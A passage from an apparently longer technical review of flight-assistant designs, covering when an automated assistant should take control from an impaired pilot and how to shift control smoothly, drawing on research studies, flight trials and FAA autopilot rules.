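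Choosing F and M is partly a value judgement. Counting a crash as thousands of times worse than an interruption makes the threshold so low that the assistant takes over at the slightest doubt. In that case F is probably too small, because frequent needless takeovers may lead pilots to distrust the assistant or switch it off, and then it can't help when they need it.

### How the time margin changes the threshold

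An assistant that holds back can reconsider a few seconds later, so the harm from a missed takeover, M, is the harm that occurs before the next opportunity. M is small when there is plenty of time, but it rises as time runs out because there may be no next opportunity. The threshold for taking over therefore falls.

A simple way to model this is to make M inversely proportional to the time margin, T. The pilot in the running example has a margin of 103 seconds when lightning strikes. If M is 20 at that moment and F stays at 1, then

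M = 20 × 103 ÷ T.

| Time after the strike | Height | Time margin | M | Takeover threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 1,500 feet | 103 seconds | 20 | 0.048 |
| 9 seconds | 1,395 feet | 94 seconds | 22 | 0.044 |
| 30 seconds | 1,150 feet | 73 seconds | 28 | 0.034 |
| 60 seconds | 800 feet | 43 seconds | 48 | 0.020 |
| 90 seconds | 450 feet | 13 seconds | 160 | 0.006 |

For the pilot whose reading was calm, p was 0.022. If p stayed there and the descent remained steady, the assistant would wait about 56 seconds before taking over. In practice, further calm readings and sensible control inputs should lower p, so the pilot would keep control for longer.

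Suppose the same pilot pushes the nose down at the tenth second and doubles the descent rate. Even if 300 feet were still enough to stop the faster descent, the margin would drop from 93 seconds to 46. The threshold would halve from 0.043 to 0.022, which is just low enough for a takeover. The push is also evidence that something is wrong, so p would rise. A rule that combines the path with the pilot's condition can therefore trigger a takeover at 10 seconds, while the 100-foot path trigger would not activate until nearly 19.

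The formula fails close to the ground. As T approaches zero, so does the threshold, even though a takeover can no longer help by then. The assistant has to act while there is still time to recover. F also rises near the runway, because taking the controls from a competent pilot just before touchdown could cause an accident. If F had grown to 10 by the ninetieth second, the threshold would be 0.059, higher than at the start. If a designer raised M without accounting for the rise in F, the assistant would be most likely to take over when doing so was most dangerous.

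### Air-Guardian

Air-Guardian, an early design from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lets the pilot fly by default and takes over when a mismatch in attention suggests that the pilot is looking in the wrong place. In *Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention*, Yin, Chahine and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network, the guardian, to imitate two hours of expert flying in a simulator. The guardian receives the same images as the pilot and continuously produces its own control commands.

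An algorithm called VisualBackProp shows what the guardian is responding to by tracing how strongly each pixel of the image influenced the network's output. The resulting attention map might be brightest around the next waypoint. An eye tracker records where the pilot is looking. In some tests, instead of eye tracking, the researchers used the attention map of a second network they had trained to imitate a human pilot.

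The system then reduces each map to a single point, its weighted centre:

d = Σwᵢxᵢ ÷ Σwᵢ,

where xᵢ is the position of pixel i and wᵢ is its weight in the map. If the distance between the pilot's point and the guardian's point exceeds a chosen limit, a switch called I changes from 0 to 1 and the guardian intervenes. The equation printed for this rule has the inequality the other way round, giving the guardian control when the two points are close. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the text repeatedly describes the opposite.

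A weighted centre discards a lot of information. If the guardian responded equally to obstacles on the left and right, the centre would lie between them, and a pilot looking at the empty space there would appear to agree with the guardian. Yin and colleagues partly address this by using a type of network whose maps tend to highlight one main goal. In their comparison, a more common type produced maps with bright areas in many places.

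Once the system has set I, an optimisation chooses the commands u for the next several time steps by minimising

Σ ( ‖uᵢ − uᵢ(pilot)‖ + I × ‖uᵢ − uᵢ(guardian)‖ ),

where i now counts time steps and each term has an adjustable weight. When I is 0, only the distance from the pilot's commands matters. When I is 1, the result also has to stay close to the guardian's commands, and the weights determine whose have more influence. The equation therefore allows a compromise between the two. In the simulator test, however, control switched fully, so the authority share (λ) jumped between 0 and 1 without any blending of commands.

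Six people with no training in the task each steered a simulated aircraft through a canyon ten times alone and ten times with the guardian. They had collisions in 46 percent of flights alone and 23 percent with the guardian. Yin and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0004, meaning a difference this large would rarely arise by chance. A simple comparison of the two sets of 60 flights gives a weaker p-value of about 0.008, and even that calculation treats each person's ten flights as independent. The guardian probably helped these six people, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

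The researchers chose untrained people because the guardian, with its limited training, was no better than a professional pilot. The experiment therefore shows that a fairly competent network can help beginners. It did not test whether the guardian would help a skilled pilot who was briefly startled. It also did not compare the attention-triggered guardian with one that flew the whole time or took over at random, so some of the improvement may have come from giving the beginners less control.

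In the field trial, six people each flew a four-rotor drone towards a red camping chair 16 times, with the guardian helping on half of those flights. With its help, the drone's greatest distance from the straight-line route was about 17 percent smaller on average, and its top speed was about 29 percent lower. The speed result is statistically much stronger than the distance result, which was borderline. The lower speed is probably safer, but it may just reflect how the experts in the training data flew.

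Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot fully guarantee safety, because the guardian does not check the pilot's commands while its attention aligns with the pilot's. A pilot could look straight at an obstacle and steer into it. The paper includes a mathematical proof of safety, but the proof assumes that the guardian's commands are always safe. It also treats an attention map as a measure of how commands change when the image changes. This is reasonable for the network's map, but a person's gaze reveals much less about what their hands will do.

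Monitoring the pilot's attention may let the assistant take over sooner. MIT News' *AI copilot enhances human precision for safer aviation* contrasts this approach with systems that intervene only after a safety limit has been broken. It also reports feedback that an indicator, such as a bar, would make it clearer when the guardian takes control. Without one, a startled pilot might spend the first seconds of a takeover wondering why the controls stopped responding.

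### Comparing consequences

Later designs have tried to compare the consequences of intervening with those of not intervening. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024) built a copilot that intervenes only when its action has a higher expected value than the human's across all the goals the human might have. In the lightning example, the copilot would allow a left turn, which might make sense if the pilot wanted to break off the approach, but would correct a steep dive at 1,000 feet, which is bad for every goal.

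This prevents many needless takeovers, since disagreeing with the pilot is no longer enough reason for the assistant to intervene. McMahan and colleagues tested the method with people playing *Lunar Lander*, a simple spacecraft-landing game. Players controlled the craft better with the selective copilot than they did alone or with a copilot that constantly mixed its inputs with theirs, and they preferred the selective one. In a real aircraft, the method would need reliable estimates of how good each action is, including during failures that rarely appear in training data.

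Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, add the cost of switching itself. In the simplest case, with the human flying, their rule transfers control to the automation when

C(human) − C(automation) ≥ h + a,

where each C is the expected future cost with that party in control, and h and a are the costs of the switch to the human and the automation. Unlike the basic threshold, this rule looks several steps ahead, and a takeover that would soon need reversing is less attractive because each switch has a price. In a simulation of a drone holding its altitude, the method had a lower total cost than leaving either party in control throughout.

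As it stands, the rule would not work for a dazed pilot, because control passes from the human to the automation only if both agree. The model includes a probability that the human will override the automation, but Banik and Hovakimyan have not yet calibrated it on real operators.

AdaptiveCoPilot, which Wen and colleagues developed in 2025, guides the pilot without taking control. According to the review *Digital Assistant in Aviation*, it adjusts the visual, spoken and written guidance in the cockpit to suit the pilot's mental state.

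### The Cognitive Cockpit

British researchers had worked out how to combine several triggers more than two decades earlier, when they designed an assistant for fast-jet pilots in the Cognitive Cockpit project, funded by the Ministry of Defence. *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, a 2002 conference paper by Taylor, Brown and Dickson, connects this assistant to the older idea of a "safety net" that would temporarily override an incapacitated pilot. Pilots had cautiously accepted that idea, but they doubted its reliability and its usefulness in combat, and overriding their authority "proved hard to sell".

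The assistant had three parts. One estimated the pilot's state from signals such as brain activity, heart rate, gaze and use of the controls. Another monitored the aircraft and its surroundings and recommended actions. The third compared the pilot's actions with the mission plan and managed how much the computer did. This comparison is a kind of mismatch trigger.

Taylor and colleagues considered what each of the three parts would detect if a pilot became spatially disoriented, with a false sense of the aircraft's position, motion or attitude. They expected a pilot who was unaware of the disorientation to seem relaxed and continue the planned task, so monitoring the pilot and the plan would give only weak evidence of it. An unexplained loss of height would give strong evidence. If the pilot knew that something was wrong but could not recover, all three parts should give clear signs. These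 were informed expectations, not measurements, but they match the later findings on startle, in which bodily arousal was a poor guide to how much help pilots needed.

The design also avoided an all-or-nothing choice by giving each task one of six levels of automation:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| Commanded | Nothing, as the pilot has full control |
| 1, At call | Gives advice if the pilot asks for it |
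| 2, Advisory | Gives advice unprompted |
| 3, In support | Gives advice, and acts if the pilot authorises it |
| 4, Direct support | Acts unless the pilot revokes the action |
| 5, Automatic | Acts by itself, though the pilot can interrupt |

Before the flight, the pilot agreed which levels each task could use and what would trigger a change. Taylor and colleagues called these agreements contracts. They were meant to preserve the pilot's authority, because even an automatic takeover would follow a rule the pilot had accepted in advance. Milder responses have a smaller F in the takeover threshold. An unnecessary "check altitude" does little harm, so the assistant can give that advice at a much lower p than it would need to take the controls.

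One storyboard shows the levels rising as a disoriented pilot loses control. The assistant first advises the pilot to check altitude and heading, then gives instructions to roll right and pull up. When the aircraft is almost upside down, 1,000 feet above the ground and still descending, the assistant announces an automatic recovery and returns it to level flight. A test pilot had repeatedly flown the earlier part of the mission, which involved missile attacks and a fuel leak, but the recovery was a worked example. It illustrates the logic but is not evidence that the system would have reacted in time.

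### The DARWIN flight trials

DARWIN, a European project developing assistants for flights, or parts of flights, with a single pilot, has since flight-tested graded responses in a real aircraft. *Digital Assistants for Reducing Workload & Increasing collaboratioN*, a progress report in the European Commission's CORDIS research database, describes two monitors. One detects drowsiness, sleep and obvious incapacitation. The other estimates the pilot's current and upcoming workload so that the system can reassign tasks before the pilot has too many. The report lists multitasking and switching between unrelated tasks as effects that the workload monitor still has to account for.

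Honeywell's pilot monitor uses a camera. AIN reports that its software processes blinking, the duration of eye closure, yawning and head posture every 30 seconds to assess whether the pilot is drowsy, asleep or otherwise incapacitated. The monitor can sound an alarm to rouse the pilot. It is useful to watch the face as well as the controls because a study of 28 flights with an Airbus activity monitor, cited by Roelen and colleagues, found that pilots' inputs alone were not enough to assess impairment from fatigue.

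*Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* (2025), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes four flights that four test pilots made with an AI co-pilot in May 2025, in a four-seat Pipistrel Panthera near Gorizia in north-eastern Italy. When a pilot acted drowsy, the system gave several levels of alert and took over some of the pilot's tasks. When a pilot acted incapacitated, it started an emergency automatic landing procedure. When the crews simulated a passenger falling ill, it relieved the pilot of tasks such as suggesting a diversion or contacting air traffic control.

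These flights showed that the responses could work together in a real aircraft. They were a weak test of the decision to take over, because the pilots were acting and there were only four flights. DLR's account gives no rates of false or missed alarms, so readers cannot tell whether the system's thresholds were sensible.

Honeywell has tested drowsiness detection more thoroughly, using simulators, several of its own test aircraft and tired employees in Brno, Czech Republic. By October 2025, an unnamed airline had been trying the monitor on an Airbus A321 for 18 months. Incapacitation detection is harder to validate, as Honeywell acknowledges, because researchers can deprive volunteers of sleep but cannot induce strokes in them. Another European project, RESPONSE, aims to track the transition into incapacitation, according to CORDIS. Detecting that transition could give an assistant more time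 than it would have if it waited until the pilot was unconscious.

The 30-second processing interval suits drowsiness, which develops slowly, often during cruise. It would be too long after the lightning strike at 1,500 feet, because the aircraft would descend 350 feet in a single interval.

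## Shifting control gradually between pilot and assistant

An assistant can act without taking full control at once. *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy, 2020) distinguishes between trading control, supervising, and combined control, in which the human and the machine act at the same time. The table lists the forms of combined control separately because they behave very differently in an emergency.

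| Arrangement | How it works |
|---|---|
| Trading | Either the pilot or the assistant flies, and control passes between them |
| Supervising | One flies while the other adjusts its goals or settings |
| Blending | The aircraft follows a weighted average of both commands |
| Force feedback | The assistant pushes on the stick that the pilot is holding |
| Safety filter | The pilot flies, and the assistant changes only unsafe commands |

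### Blending two commands

The blended command is

u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_assistant,

where λ is the authority share. Suppose that after the lightning strike the pilot pulls back and commands 10° nose-up, while the assistant commands 5° nose-down (illustrative figures). With λ = 0.25, the aircraft receives

0.75 × 10° + 0.25 × (−5°) = 6.25° nose-up.

With λ = 0.5 it receives 2.5° nose-up, and with λ = 1 it receives the assistant's 5° nose-down.

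*Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016) describes this kind of average as the usual way to combine human and machine commands in many areas of robotics, including powered wheelchairs. Some designs keep the weights fixed. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) gives the operator and the robot equal weights, chosen by rule of thumb. Trading control is the special case in which λ takes only the values 0 and 1, as in Air-Guardian's simulator test.

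The formula treats the pilot's command as fixed, but a pilot who asks for 10° and gets 2.5° will probably pull harder. To get 10° despite the assistant, the pilot has to command

u_pilot = (10° − λu_assistant) ÷ (1 − λ),

which is 15° when λ = 0.25 and 25° when λ = 0.5. The pilot can therefore cancel the assistant's help without realising that it is there. This also stores up trouble for later. If the assistant lets go while the pilot is pulling for 25°, the aircraft suddenly receives the full 25°.

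### Switching without a jolt

A jolt is a rapid change in the blended command. If r stands for how fast each quantity is changing per second, the command changes at the rate

(1 − λ)r_pilot + λr_assistant + r_λ(u_assistant − u_pilot).

The last term comes from the switch itself. In the pitch example, the two commands are 15° apart, so raising λ from 0 to 1 instantly makes the command jump by 15°. Limiting r_λ spreads the change over several seconds, but the pilot then keeps some influence for longer.

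Suppose instead that the startled pilot has pushed the nose down and doubled the descent rate to 1,400 feet a minute, while the assistant commands the original 700. The excess is 11.7 feet a second and shrinks steadily to zero as λ rises, so the aircraft loses 11.7 × D ÷ 2 feet more altitude in a shift lasting D seconds than it would in an instant one. This assumes that the aircraft follows the blended command immediately.

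| Duration of the shift | Limit on λ | Change in the pitch command | Extra height lost in the dive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | None | 15° at once | 0 feet |
| 2 seconds | 0.5 per second | 7.5° per second | 12 feet |
| 4 seconds | 0.25 per second | 3.75° per second | 23 feet |
| 10 seconds | 0.1 per second | 1.5° per second | 58 feet |

Ten seconds after the strike, at 1,383 feet, the aircraft has enough height for even the slowest of these shifts. At 450 feet, if the pilot needs the last 300 feet to recover, it has only 150 feet to spare. It would lose 175 feet during a 10-second shift and 35 feet during a 2-second shift. The limit on λ should therefore loosen as the time margin shrinks. One simple rule would be to use no more than a tenth of the margin for the shift, which allows 4.6 seconds at 1,383 feet and 0.6 seconds at 450. Everyone on board would feel the faster shift, but it would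 leave the aircraft with more height.

A limit on λ does not cap the first term in the rate equation, (1 − λ)r_pilot. If the startled pilot jerks the stick by 20° halfway through the shift, the command still jumps by 10°. The assistant would also have to limit how fast the blended command can change, or stop using the pilot's input sooner.

The assistant can take full control at once without a jolt if it first sets its own command equal to the pilot's. The difference u_assistant − u_pilot is then zero, so λ can jump to 1 without changing the combined command. The assistant then eases towards its own target. If it started from 10° nose-up with a target of 5° nose-down and closed half the remaining gap each second, it would command 2.5° nose-up after one second, 1.25° nose-down after two and about 3.1° nose-down after three. Any jerks on the pilot's stick after the switch would have no effect.

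Ordinary autopilots already avoid abrupt changes when they take control. Garmin's *Basic Autopilot Operation* explains that an autopilot engaged with no guidance selected holds the aircraft's current attitude. If guidance is already active, the autopilot pitches and rolls smoothly to follow it. Holding the current attitude is a poor choice when that attitude is the problem, as in a stall. An emergency assistant could therefore match the pilot's command at the moment of the switch, but would have to depart from it quickly.

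### The US rule on jolts and overrides

American certification rules for airliners already limit how much an autopilot may disturb the aircraft when it switches on or off (14 CFR 25.1329, in eCFR's *Flight guidance system*). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted the current text in 2006 to correct weaknesses in these systems, according to its *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006).

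The section defines a transient as a disturbance in the control or flight path that does not fit the crew's inputs or the surrounding conditions. A minor transient does not significantly reduce safety margins, and the crew can deal with it easily. A significant transient may considerably reduce those margins and cause non-fatal injuries, but recovery must not require "exceptional piloting skill, alertness, or strength". Engaging the autopilot, switching its mode or sensors, or disengaging it in normal conditions must not cause more than a minor transient. Disengaging it in rare or abnormal conditions is allowed to cause a significant one.

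If regulators applied these limits to an emergency assistant, the limits would be stricter for takeovers than for handbacks. A takeover is an engagement, and the section has no emergency exception for engagements, while a handback after a lightning strike could be as rough as a significant transient. The limits would therefore permit the larger disturbance just when the pilot may be least able to handle it. A startled pilot may also lack ordinary alertness, so a recovery that does not require exceptional alertness could still be too hard. It is also unclear whether a deliberate recovery manoeuvre that opposes the pilot would count as a transient, because the FAA wrote the rule for systems that crews switch on themselves.

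Other paragraphs deal with confusion about who is flying. Each pilot must have a quick-disconnect control on the control wheel or its equivalent. The system must show its current mode by some means other than the position of a switch. When the autopilot disengages, both pilots must get a visual and an audible warning unlike any other in the cockpit.

The autopilot must also not create a hazard when a pilot applies force against it. The FAA's compliance guidance, *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), defines an override as an action to prevent, oppose or alter what the system is doing without first disengaging it. The autopilot should disconnect when a pilot applies a significant force. On some aircraft types, 25 pounds at the control column or wheel is enough outside the approach. Manufacturers may set a higher threshold for approach and landing to prevent accidental disconnections.

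A smaller, steady force can cause a problem that is harder to notice. The trim system adjusts the aircraft so that it holds a pitch attitude without constant effort. If a pilot keeps light pressure on the controls against the autopilot, the automatic trim could gradually adjust in the opposite direction, and the aircraft would pitch abruptly when the autopilot disconnected. This is the same kind of hidden build-up as the 25° pull in the blending example. The FAA tells designers to prevent such hazards and to warn crews before a disconnection that could cause a significant transient, a principle it calls "bark before bite".

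### Experiments on trading and supervising

Eraslan and colleagues tested how the timing of a switch affects control, although in their experiments the human stepped in when the autopilot was struggling. They argue that current autopilots often hand control back late and abruptly because they disengage only when they can no longer handle the situation, as happened when Air France 447 lost its speed data.

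They propose to watch the aircraft's capacity for manoeuvre, meaning how much further its control surfaces can move before they reach their limits. For one surface at one moment, this is

c = 1 − |u| ÷ u_max.

A surface with a limit of 3 units has a quarter of its capacity left at 2.25 units and none at 3. The overall score is the root-mean-square, over the time after the failure, of the capacity left in the most limited surface at each moment, divided by a desired reserve. Control passes to the pilot when the smoothed rate of change in capacity is at least three standard deviations from its normal average.

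In the main experiment, 15 people, one of them an airline pilot, used a joystick to keep a dot inside a moving circle on a laptop. An autopilot did the task until a simulated failure made the aircraft respond more sluggishly and with an extra delay of 0.2 seconds. A sound then signaled the participant to take over, and the researchers varied when it played.

| Signal to take over | Delay after the failure | Tracking error | Rise in error around the failure |
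|---|---|---|---|
| None, autopilot throughout | – | 478 | – |
| Immediate | 0 seconds | 354 | 82 |
| Triggered by capacity | 1.1 seconds | 348 | 26 |
| Late | 5.5 seconds | 383 | 216 |

The last column shows the researchers' measure of a bumpless transfer, which compares tracking error in the ten seconds after the failure with error in the ten seconds before. Error clearly rose more when the signal came late. It rose least with the capacity trigger, which suggests that an instant handover is not always the smoothest. However, overall tracking error was not significantly lower with the capacity trigger than with an immediate signal.

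The "bump" measure includes the failing autopilot's errors as well as the jolt of the switch. Participants needed about a second to respond, so after a late signal the autopilot was still flying for more than six of the ten seconds. Timing made no clear difference in a version with a milder failure and only three participants, where the rises were 209 for the immediate signal, 203 for the capacity trigger and 196 for the late signal.

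The capacity scores are also hard to interpret. The autopilot scored highest, at 8.92 against about 7 for the human takeovers, because it barely used the control surfaces while the aircraft strayed. A dazed pilot who did nothing would also score well. Under the published formula, scores in this experiment could not exceed about 1.33, so the printed values must be on some other scale, and only their order is informative.

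The second experiment tested supervision. Ten of the same people watched an adaptive autopilot, one that adjusts itself as the aircraft changes, fly a simulated F-16 fighter through two failures that left the control surfaces only 20 and then 15 percent effective. They set a single number, μ, which made the autopilot hold back from the limits of the control surfaces. Once the autopilot's intended command, v, enters a buffer zone that begins at b, the command becomes

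(v + μb) ÷ (1 + μ).

With a limit of 3 and a buffer that starts at 2.25, an intended command of 3 becomes 2.63 when μ is 1 and 2.33 when μ is 9. A larger μ therefore preserves more capacity, but the aircraft follows its original target less closely.

With human help, the system scored 1.16 for capacity, compared with 0.81 to 0.92 for three autopilots working alone, and tracked its target better. It did better still when given an estimate of each failure's severity. The researchers supplied this estimate automatically, with a fixed error of 0.2, so the experiment doesn't show that people could have provided it. Participants had also learned suitable values of μ for single failures beforehand, and sounds and coloured lines told them when each failure occurred.

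Eraslan and colleagues call the work a first step and want larger studies in realistic simulators. Both arrangements also depended on a person who was waiting for a signal and ready to act, which is a more basic limitation when the pilot is startled. Choosing μ requires the kind of thinking that startle and surprise disrupt.

### When the average is unsafe

Blending has a deeper problem than jolts. Suppose that a hill lies straight ahead and covers 10° on either side of the nose. The pilot steers 20° left and the assistant 20° right, and either would miss it. Counting right as positive, the blended heading is

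−20° + 40°λ.

With λ = 0.5, the aircraft flies straight at the hill. Any value of λ between 0.25 and 0.75 also points it at some part of the hill. A gradual takeover passes through that range, so a 4-second shift aims the aircraft at the hill for 2 seconds and a 10-second shift for 5. Matching commands doesn't help, because if the assistant starts from the pilot's left turn and eases over to the right, the aircraft's heading still crosses the hill. If the hill is close, the assistant should accept the left turn, since it is safe.

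Some commands have no meaningful average. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) gives the example of a robot that can move up or right but cannot do something in between. Landing and climbing away are similar, because an aircraft that does half of each close to the runway may fail to do either.

Trautman traces the failure to the formula's assumption that the human and the machine will each do exactly one thing. The proposed alternative, generalised shared control, keeps several possible futures for each and chooses the combination that is most probable given the human's inputs, the machine's plans and the obstacles. In a simplified example with illustrative numbers, the assistant gives going right a weight of 0.6 and going left 0.4, while the pilot's inputs suggest left with a probability of 0.9. If the two must agree, left scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and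 right scores 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The assistant therefore goes left, although it would have chosen right on its own.

In one of Trautman's examples, someone who has been texting in a self-driving car looks up, wrongly believes that a crash is coming, and jerks the wheel. If the car trades control, it gives the driver full authority at the worst moment. If it blends, it averages a safe path with a dangerous one. Generalised shared control ignores the sudden steering because none of the car's plausible paths leads into oncoming traffic.

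A simpler fix is to keep the average and add a collision guard that rejects unsafe human inputs. This also saves the startled driver, but Trautman argues that it fails in heavy traffic, where the car can find no route that counts as safe enough. The car then stays put and keeps overriding a driver who has spotted a gap.

The argument against blending is strong because it rests on a proof and can be illustrated with a single hill. The case for the replacement is weaker because Trautman's examples are thought experiments and the method needs good estimates of what the human intends. A startled jerk to the left is a reflex, so it is poor evidence of intention. On a road, the assistant can recognize the jerk as a mistake because there is no safe path to the left. In open sky there usually is one, so the assistant might follow the jerk and take the aircraft off the approach.

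### Filtering out unsafe commands

A safety filter, which robotics researchers developed from the collision guard, passes a command through unchanged unless it would lead to danger. In the hill example, a filter would leave the pilot's left turn alone. A filter can also correct a blended command. In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) applied one after the blend, when software converts the desired motion into movements of a robot's joints. With the filter, the robot spent less time violating safety limits and kept further from obstacles, with no loss in task performance. People who operated it in virtual reality also trusted it more and felt less interference.

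Filters differ mainly in when they step in. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, describe a last-resort filter that leaves the human alone until the final moment at which a failure is still avoidable, then takes over completely. They developed a smoother alternative based on a control barrier function, a number h that is positive when the system is safe and falls towards zero as danger approaches. The filter chooses the command closest to the human's, subject to the condition that

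h(next) − h(now) ≥ −αh(now),

where α is between 0 and 1. The safety reserve may shrink by no more than a fraction α at each step, so the restriction tightens gradually.

For the pilot on final approach, let h be the height above a floor of 300 feet, and let α be 5 percent per second. These figures are illustrative and assume the descent rate can change instantly. At 1,500 feet, the filter would allow a descent of 60 feet a second, or 3,600 feet a minute, so it would not restrict the pilot's startled dive of 1,400 feet a minute. It would start slowing that dive at about 767 feet, and by 400 feet it would allow only 300 feet a minute. A last-resort filter would have intervened later and pulled up hard.

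The same filter would prevent a normal landing. A steady descent of 700 feet a minute would reach the limit at about 533 feet, and the aircraft would never get below 300. A usable filter needs a definition of safety that includes the runway, the correct descent path and a permitted touchdown speed. If the designer gets that definition wrong, the filter will enforce the wrong limits.

Oh and colleagues compared their smooth filter with a last-resort one in a car-racing simulator. They divided 83 people into three groups. One group had no help, and the other two each drove for ten minutes with one of the filters. The smooth filter intervened for more of the driving time (30.3 percent, compared with 19.7 percent) but changed the driver's input less (0.184 on average, compared with 0.305, on the study's scale). Drivers with the smooth filter felt more in control, and they left the track less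 often than drivers with no help. The two filters did not differ significantly in safety, and neither clearly reduced collisions with other cars.

The smooth filter was more pleasant to use and about as safe, which matters if pilots are to leave it on. But both filters relied on a neural network that learned to estimate safety from about three weeks of simulated driving, and its estimates cannot guarantee that the car stays safe. The drivers were also alert, and arrows on the screen showed them each correction. A filter cannot help a dazed pilot who does nothing dangerous but fails to start the next task.

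### Pushing back through the stick

When a filter silently changes a pilot's command, the aircraft's motion no longer matches the stick. In *Flying by Feeling*, researchers at Delft University of Technology warn that overruling a pilot may confuse the pilot about what the automation is doing, even when lights or sounds signal the intervention. They recommend letting the pilot feel the correction. In *Haptic shared control*, Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011) had already proposed applying continuous forces to a shared control to shift authority smoothly while leaving the human with the final say.

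Force feedback is closely related to blending. In a simple model, the pilot's arm acts like a spring of stiffness k_pilot that pulls the stick towards the position the pilot wants, and the assistant acts like a second spring of stiffness k_assistant. The stick settles at the weighted average of the two positions, with

λ = k_assistant ÷ (k_pilot + k_assistant).

If the pilot's arm is three times as stiff as the assistant's spring, λ is 0.25 and the stick in the pitch example settles at 6.25° nose-up. If the pilot tenses up and the arm becomes nine times as stiff as the spring, λ falls to 0.1 and the stick settles at 8.5°. Unlike ordinary blending, this method lets the pilot change the authority share instantly, without a button. Near the hill, the stick could still settle in the middle, but the pilot would feel the opposing push and could resist it or give way.

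This is also the main weakness after a startle, because the reflex tenses the muscles. The pilot could take authority from the assistant without meaning to, just when the pilot's control is poorest. Smisek and Mugge think one fixed strength of guidance is probably not enough for complex tasks, and have studied systems that adjust the strength according to the user's grip. An involuntary grip could also cause unintended changes in guidance in those systems.

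The forces can also make control unstable, because a push moves the pilot's hand, which changes the command, which changes the push. Zhang and Tron (2024), in *Safe and Stable Teleoperation of Quadrotor UAVs under Haptic Shared Autonomy*, combined force feedback with a safety filter for a four-rotor drone and limited the force to keep this loop stable. They tested the method in simulation and on a real drone. Altunkaya, Erol and colleagues (2024), in *Active Sidestick Control Integration for Enhanced Aircraft Flight Envelope Protection*, note that protective forces in a sidestick may make an aircraft significantly less agile.

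The evidence from pilots is mixed. *Design and evaluation of a Flight Envelope Protection haptic feedback system* describes a Delft design that stiffened the stick, made it vibrate near the aircraft's limits and could shift its centre to help with a recovery. Performance improved in both test scenarios, workload ratings did not change, and all the pilots liked it. *Evaluating Stick Stiffness and Position Guidance for Feedback on Flight Envelope Protection* reports that a different design, based on vibrations that were stronger in one direction, brought no improvement the first time pilots met an emergency, although it may have helped with training. For startle, the first encounter matters most. A push in the right direction may help before the pilot understands it, while having to work out what a vibration means gives the pilot another problem to solve.

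### Electronic Stability and Protection

Garmin's Electronic Stability and Protection (ESP), a system for ordinary light aircraft, uses the autopilot's motors to apply graded force that pushes the controls back towards normal flight while the pilot is flying by hand. The FAA has approved it, and thousands of aircraft have it, according to Plane & Pilot's *How Safe Is Light Plane Envelope Protection?*.

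Garmin's *GFC 600 Automatic Flight Control System Pilot's Guide* (2024) sets out how the force varies with bank angle in one version.

| Bank angle | ESP's response |
|---|---|
| Rising to 45° | No force until 45°, where ESP engages |
| 45° to 60° | The force grows to its maximum |
| 60° to 75° | The maximum force continues |
| 75° | ESP disengages |
| Falling back to 30° | The force fades, and ESP disengages at 30° |

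The gap between engaging at 45° and disengaging at 30° keeps the force from switching on and off repeatedly near the limit. A writer for AOPA, an American pilots' association, tried ESP in a Cirrus SR22 and estimated the force at 45° to be 10 pounds. If the force grows evenly between 30° and 60°, the maximum would be about 20 pounds. ESP also responds to steep pitch angles and excessive speed, and on some aircraft to an approaching stall. On most aircraft, the pitch force reaches its maximum 5° beyond the set limit.

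If ESP has been active for more than 10 seconds out of any 20, the autopilot announces "Engaging Autopilot" and levels the aircraft. The system moves from pushing to taking over without measuring the pilot's condition. The pilot can always overpower the push, interrupt ESP by holding a button, or switch it off by holding the button for 5 seconds.

ESP would probably do little for the pilot whose aircraft is struck by lightning. It normally works down to 200 feet, so it would be available at 1,500 feet. But at an illustrative speed of 90 knots, doubling the descent rate from 700 to 1,400 feet a minute steepens the path by only about 4.4°, which may not reach any pitch limit. ESP guards attitude and speed and has no information about the intended approach path. If the startled pilot did exceed a pitch limit and resisted ESP's push on the controls, the aircraft would lose another 233 feet at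 that descent rate in the 10 seconds before the autopilot engaged.

The lightning may also have disabled ESP altogether. It uses the same sensors, processors and motors as the autopilot, so a fault that disconnects one could easily disable the other.

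## Asking the pilot first or taking over without asking

Garmin's ESP engages the autopilot without asking the pilot. An assistant could instead propose a takeover and wait for an answer. This would warn the pilot before the assistant takes control, and leave the decision to the pilot, who may have seen something the sensors missed. But the pilot has to notice the question, understand it and reply, and a startled pilot may not do that in time.

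Pilots generally want the automation to ask before acting. The 206 airline pilots who answered Olson and Sarter's survey, *Automation Management Strategies*, strongly preferred "management by consent", in which the automation cannot act until the pilot agrees. They said this was mainly because they wanted to stay in control. They were more open to "management by exception", in which the automation can act on its own, when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical. After the lightning strike in the running example, time is short and workload is high, but few tasks are more critical than flying an aircraft close to the ground, so the survey doesn't settle what pilots would want.

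A pilot can also agree to something without understanding it. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while responding to air traffic control. In each descent, either the controller's instruction combined incompatible goals or the automation carried it out wrongly. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected. A dazed pilot who accepts an offer to hold the descent might not notice that the assistant is also about to change the flap setting.

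### The US Army experiment

The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory has directly compared asking the pilot first with taking over without asking. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) recruited 24 qualified Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours, for *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*. Each aviator did four jobs at once on a computer: pressing a button when a light came on, retuning a radio on request, keeping a drifting circle on target with a joystick, and balancing the fuel in two tanks. An automated system could take over any of these jobs.

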